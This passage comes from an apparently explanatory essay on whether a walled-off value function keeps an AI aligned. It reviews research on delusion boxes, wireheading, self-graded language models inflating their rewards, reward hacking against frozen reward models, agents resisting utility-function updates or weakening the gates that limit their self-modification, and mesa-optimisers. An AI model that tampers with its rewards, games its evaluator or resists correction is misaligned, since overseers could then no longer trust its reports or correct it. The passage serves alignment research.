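He objects that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether something shaped like a paperclip is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. A superintelligent machine might decide it isn't, and stop long before that point. Defining the goal in technical terms would not settle every such question, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.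 For example, an instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, would be hard to follow today.

This is a good objection to the expectation that fixed wording will produce fixed behaviour. But as Totschnig acknowledges, defenders of the finality argument can reply that the goal is nominally the same and only the agent's interpretation of it has changed.

His other objection, which he considers decisive, is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, rather than pursue any goal people gave it.

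This objection has the same gap as Loosemore's argument. Suppose the paperclip agent concludes that no value supports making paperclips. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would still expect 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it drops it. For the conclusion to affect its choice, something in the agent's design must let conclusions about values change what it pursues. Humans seem to work like this at least some of the time, and training on human writing might produce an AI that does too. Totschnig gives a reason to think such agents are possible, but not that every sufficiently intelligent agent would be one.

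He concludes that we need not fear an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but also that we cannot count on AI to be an obedient servant. The second conclusion is easier to defend, because it needs only the claim that some systems might revise their goals, while the first depends on his stronger claim about all general AI.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises another objection to the finality argument: rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This claim is about what counts as irrational and leaves open what a particular agent will do. It is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' theorem, in which the realistic agent compares its options before it gives anything up. But an agent that cared only about the present step could give up the goal it would have at the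 next step without losing anything it cares about, so the usual reason for preserving goals applies only to agents that care about the future.

### Goals designed to be updated

Designers may want an AI's values to improve as it learns. Skalse and Shovelain show in *Updating Utility Functions* that neither obvious way of scoring future outcomes allows this. If the AI scores an outcome with its present utility function, it will resist updates to that function. If it uses the function it would have in that outcome, it will choose a function that is easy to satisfy.

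They propose to give the AI a fixed goal that it does not yet fully know. The designers define a process that would produce a series of utility functions, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each an improvement on the last, and tell the AI to maximise the limit of the series, U∞. In their example, simulated human brains spend years studying what people value, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next group. The AI acts on its best estimate of where this process would lead, without having to run it.

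To see how this would work, suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that U∞ is function A and a 40% chance that it is function B. A bold plan scores 10 under A and −20 under B, and a cautious plan scores 6 under A and 5 under B. The expected scores are

bold plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

cautious plan: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6

Now suppose the AI can find out which function is right at a cost of 1. It would then follow the bold plan under A and the cautious one under B, for an expected score of

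0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 7

So it will investigate before it acts. What it learns may completely change its plans, but not its goal of maximising U∞. The AI's beliefs are changing, even though from outside it may look as though its values are.

The approach shifts much of the difficulty to defining the process. The process must have a limit, and whoever defines it must be confident that the limit is what people really want. If it isn't, the AI will resist attempts to replace U∞, just as the paperclip agent would protect its own function. The process must also contain, from the start, everything needed to work out the answer. Skalse and Shovelain consider letting the process gather new information, for example through a survey, but the AI might then influence the answers. They add that the method would require a fairly intelligent system and could not be used as it stands with current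 reinforcement learning agents.

### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent that never changes its utility function may still change itself in ways that make it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The agent accepts a change because it raises utility on the evidence the agent has, but the same change may make that evidence a poor guide to new cases.

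One of their examples is an agent that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It calculates a polynomial, such as w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and assigns the class according to whether the result is positive or negative. The agent can also raise the polynomial's degree, which lets the curve bend more often and may improve the fit to the examples it has seen. But a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss. At that degree, a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the agent will classify the eleventh correctly.

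The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all rules that the agent's self-modifications could lead to. They prove that, with enough examples, the agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in this family, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite.

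An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks often do well on new cases even though they can fit random labels. Wang and colleagues' result that agents can destroy their own guarantee assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater flexibility. But they point out that an agent without such a reward can still cross the boundary if nothing limits the changes it accepts.

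They propose letting the agent accept a change only if it reduces errors on separate test data by a clear margin and the new rules stay within a family whose flexibility the designers capped in advance. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule within the cap has an error rate of 10%, and each change must reduce the true error rate by at least 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

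However, the gates sometimes block changes that the agent's utility function favours, so the agent may have a motive to weaken them. Wang and colleagues say that designers must make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or put another gate in front of them. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, because the new gate also needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved it.

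*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human oversight. Developers correct AI systems through feedback, written constitutions and tests. These corrections work only if the system can generalize from a limited number of them. A self-modifying agent could lose that ability even if its walled-off utility function stayed unchanged.

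## How behaviour can change while the value function stays fixed

Even if nothing can change a robot's value function, the robot may still stop doing what its designers wanted, because its behaviour also depends on things that can change. The value function relies on information about the world, and its terms have to refer to something in the robot's model of the world. In many systems, a separate learned policy chooses the actions.

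### Tampering with the inputs

If the coffee robot maximises the reading of the weight sensor in the desk, it can put a stone on the desk instead of a cup. The scoring rule is unchanged and works as written, but the robot has not brought any coffee.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. Along with each action, the agent sends the box a small program, d, which the box applies to whatever comes back from the world:

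o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the real observation and o is what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent cannot modify itself in this part of the analysis, so its utility function is perfectly walled off. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with the box:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
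| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces observations that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent would then get without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because no reward can exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box if

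P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, a probability of just over two-thirds is enough. The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes two, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/256.

The knowledge-seeking agent would gain little from using the box because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself. But it also has no particular interest in bringing anyone coffee. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not fully proved theorems, and their last statement covers only an ideal agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment.

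An agent that deludes itself may still be dangerous. The reinforcement-learning agent has to fake only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argued that the agent's best strategy is that of an agent whose only task is to survive, because the box gives it full reward as long as its original code keeps running.

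Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested something similar on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside evaluation.

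In another condition, the models still graded themselves but the grades did not affect their reward. Their grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward, so more than half of the inflation may have been ordinary overconfidence. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while still inflating its grades, so cheating did not always replace doing the task.

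### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a way to avoid the delusion box in the paper where he argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not from what he can see, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

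In one of his examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent gets 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and will be right half the time on the other, for an average of

(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

The agent's utility depends on the variable itself, not on what the agent observes. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

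Hibbard acknowledges that his examples do not prove agents of this kind will never delude themselves. Both examples also involve some randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would no longer have this reason to protect them.

It may be harder to make the utility function refer to the right part of the model. Designers have to write the function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only supply descriptions for the agent to match to the model later. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health in its model, and may find nothing there that fits. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that a learned model is always an approximation, and that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility function.

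Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is especially hard if the model is a neural network whose internal states the designers cannot interpret. They also show that defining utility over the state of the world does not always prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. For example, a utility function that gives 1 whenever the reward sensor reads 1 fits Hibbard's general description but directly favours tampering with the sensor.

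An agent that is still learning what its designers value can also manipulate the evidence. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 to its designers and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. On this evidence, losing has an expected value of

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so the agent should avoid it. But suppose it loses and also makes its reward sensor read 1. It takes rewards as evidence of what the designers value, so it will then be certain that they wanted it to lose. If it judges its options by the beliefs it will have afterwards, losing is worth 1, and it will lose on purpose.

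Their remedy is to allow only actions that the agent does not expect, on average, to change its beliefs about what is valuable. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your beliefs, but deciding to look should not, and holding up a picture of milk as you open the door would be cheating. They prove that an agent restricted in this way has no incentive to wirehead, although it could still do so by accident. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's beliefs about rewards and about values to be consistent with each other, and the researchers do not yet know how to ensure this reliably.

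### When the agent's concepts change

An agent's *ontology* is its picture of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent adopts a better ontology but its utility function uses the terms of the old one. For example, designers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* because it has to translate its utility function into the new ontology before using it.

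De Blanc's main example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. "The right end" and "the fourth cell from the left" used to mean the same place, but they no longer do:

| Cell, from the left | Old score | New score if the goal is "the right end" | New score if the goal is "the fourth cell" |
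|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Not in the old ontology | 1 | 0 |

The two translations agree on every cell of the old corridor but rank the last two cells of the new one in opposite orders. De Blanc thinks the right-hand end is the most plausible answer, but allows that someone might choose the cell next to it. Keeping the old scores unchanged does not help us choose between the translations, because both fit those scores equally well.

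He proposes translating with a program that looks for a mapping from the new cells to the old ones, and another back, that make the two ontologies predict each other as closely as possible. For instance, the agent should be able to find a new cell's counterpart in the old corridor, work out where a move left would lead, and translate the answer back. The predictions about what it will see should also match. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the right end kept its score of 1 and every other cell got 0.

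The program matched the new middle cell about equally with each of the two old middle cells. So if the goal had been the third cell of the old corridor, the new fourth cell would have scored 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5, a score no designer would have chosen. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large ontologies.

Designers could put the translation procedure behind the wall too, but they would have to choose it before they knew what the agent would discover. If they left it outside, learning could change what the function rewards without changing the function. Totschnig raises the same problem when he asks whether a paperclip is still a paperclip when there is no paper left. The agent would not need a translation procedure if its utility function referred only to its observations, whose form stays the same, but that would give it a reason to use a delusion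 box.

### Learned optimisers

Samuel's checkers program used its scoring formula to choose each move. In many modern systems, the evaluator only trains a policy, which then chooses the actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if such a policy develops its own objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Likewise, training searches for parameters that give low error, but the network it produces may follow simple rules without searching.

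Training could also produce a network that searches, for instance by comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. People wrote the training procedure's *base objective*, but not the network's own objective, the *mesa-objective*. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so its actions could change a great deal in new situations even if the base objective stayed the same.

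If every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things instead, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. If it searches for routes to its target, it may also find new ways to reach red things that aren't doors.

Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the base objective match what the programmers want *outer alignment*, and the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective *inner alignment*. Protecting the base objective from modification preserves whatever outer alignment the designers have achieved, but does not help with inner alignment.

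"Risks from Learned Optimization" shows that a mismatch is possible, but not how common it would be. When it was published in 2019, the paper described the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. One of its examples of a network that plans, TreeQN, had planning built in by its designers, although other work had shown that networks can learn optimisation algorithms. The paper also acknowledges that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

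### Is reward the goal?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained by reward will probably not make reward its main goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and picking it up. The AI later works out that the button causes these changes. It has learned to act on thoughts about rubbish, not about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to take over the button. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

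One objection is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as putting rubbish in the bin. Selection therefore doesn't guarantee a reward optimizer, but it doesn't rule one out either, so Turner also relies on his claim that the AI will first learn to care about the task.

That claim depends on how the training works. Turner accepts that an AI that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects. Africa and Ting's models could effectively press the button from the start, because they chose their own grades. Training made high grades more common because high rewards followed them. This fits Turner's account and does not require the models to have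 wanted reward.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the post's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. A system that learns to predict reward and then chooses the plan with the highest prediction is different, because it does aim for predicted reward. He thinks his main lessons also apply to systems that use a model, but expects the set-up to substantially affect which values they learn.

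According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), Turner also objects to the strategy of writing an almost perfect objective, training an AI on it and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, designers should worry less about perfecting and protecting the objective and more about what training teaches the policy.

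### A fixed steering system in the brain

Some systems keep learning from a fixed evaluator for as long as they run. As *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out, a system that has finished training only chooses actions, whereas people go on learning from feedback while they act. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes the brain as a system that keeps learning like this in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026).

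On his account, more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. He calls this part the *Learning Subsystem*. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*, which contains genetically specified instincts. It sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, perhaps for gaining social status in humans or for burying nuts in squirrels.

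The Steering Subsystem cannot directly use the concepts that the Learning Subsystem acquires, such as debt or soy sauce, because the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. It therefore needs its own, cruder way of processing sensory input. For example, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a bird, probably from an expanding dark shape overhead. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which develop from those drives and what a person has learned. A person's goals can therefore change a great deal while the innate drives stay the same.

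Byrnes's model also shows why the contents of a walled-off evaluator matter. He lists a drive to do what a human supervisor wants among the things programmers might put in an AI's steering system, but says nobody knows how to implement it. Even if the AI learned a good concept of what its supervisor wants, a fixed evaluator would need some way to identify that concept.

One objection is that the model resembles the "triune brain" theory, which divided the brain into an old reptilian part and newer layers. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, but says his own does not depend on its account of evolution, since the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two such parts, doesn't think AI built along these lines poses a risk of catastrophic accidents. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls Byrnes's account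 a remarkable synthesis, though its author had proposed a related idea in 2016. Even if Byrnes is right about brains, his model is a better guide to an AI that keeps learning from built-in rewards than to a language model that has finished training.

### Training against a frozen evaluator

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second network that scores its answers. If they freeze the reward model, the language model can learn from the scores but cannot change the network that produces them. This is about as close as current training comes to a separate, fixed value function.

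Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared a frozen reward model with one that they kept updating. They trained two small language models on 10,000 maths problems. The reward model saw each problem, the correct answer and the policy's attempt, and judged whether the attempt was right. In a third condition, a hand-written rule checked the answers instead. The figures are average accuracy on five maths tests:

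| Source of reward | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 38.5% | 54.9% |
| Hand-written rule | 42.2% | 57.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| Updated reward model | 42.7% | 58.0% |

Training against the frozen reward model left both models much worse at maths, even as their rewards rose to nearly 1, the maximum. (Qwen's fall may be larger, because the five test scores given for it average about 29%, not 38.9%.) The reward model had not changed, but both models had learned to give answers that it wrongly accepted.

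The hand-written rule also stayed fixed during training, yet it worked almost as well as the updated reward model, so freezing an evaluator does not always cause this failure. The rule was less accurate overall than the reward model, scoring 80% against 89% on a separate test of judging maths answers, but its mistakes were safer. Although it rejected more than a third of the correct answers on that test, about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. A policy gains much more from an evaluator that accepts certain wrong answers than from one that is too strict.

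*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point with an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so training against it does no harm. Errors that favour a particular behaviour are more serious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

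The decline can be hard to notice because training often helps at first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which the score used for training kept rising, eventually reaching 72%. An independent score rose with it at first, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, and then fell. Developers who watched only the training score would have thought the model was still improving.

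### What walling off achieves

Isolating a value function from the rest of the system prevents the system from editing it and stops it from drifting as the system learns. This is most useful when the function has reliable inputs, its terms have a settled meaning, and it directly determines the actions. Samuel's program met all these conditions. It always had the exact board position, the meaning of a piece never changed, and the fixed term for piece advantage counted in every choice of move.

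But keeping the value function fixed also preserves its mistakes. Hong and colleagues got better results by changing the reward model throughout training. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline in quality, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

Updating the evaluator is also risky, because anything that can influence the new training data may be able to influence the evaluator. Hong and colleagues' reward model stayed accurate throughout training, probably because they used the strict hand-written rule to choose the correct answers it learned from. They acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to tasks without clear criteria for a correct answer.
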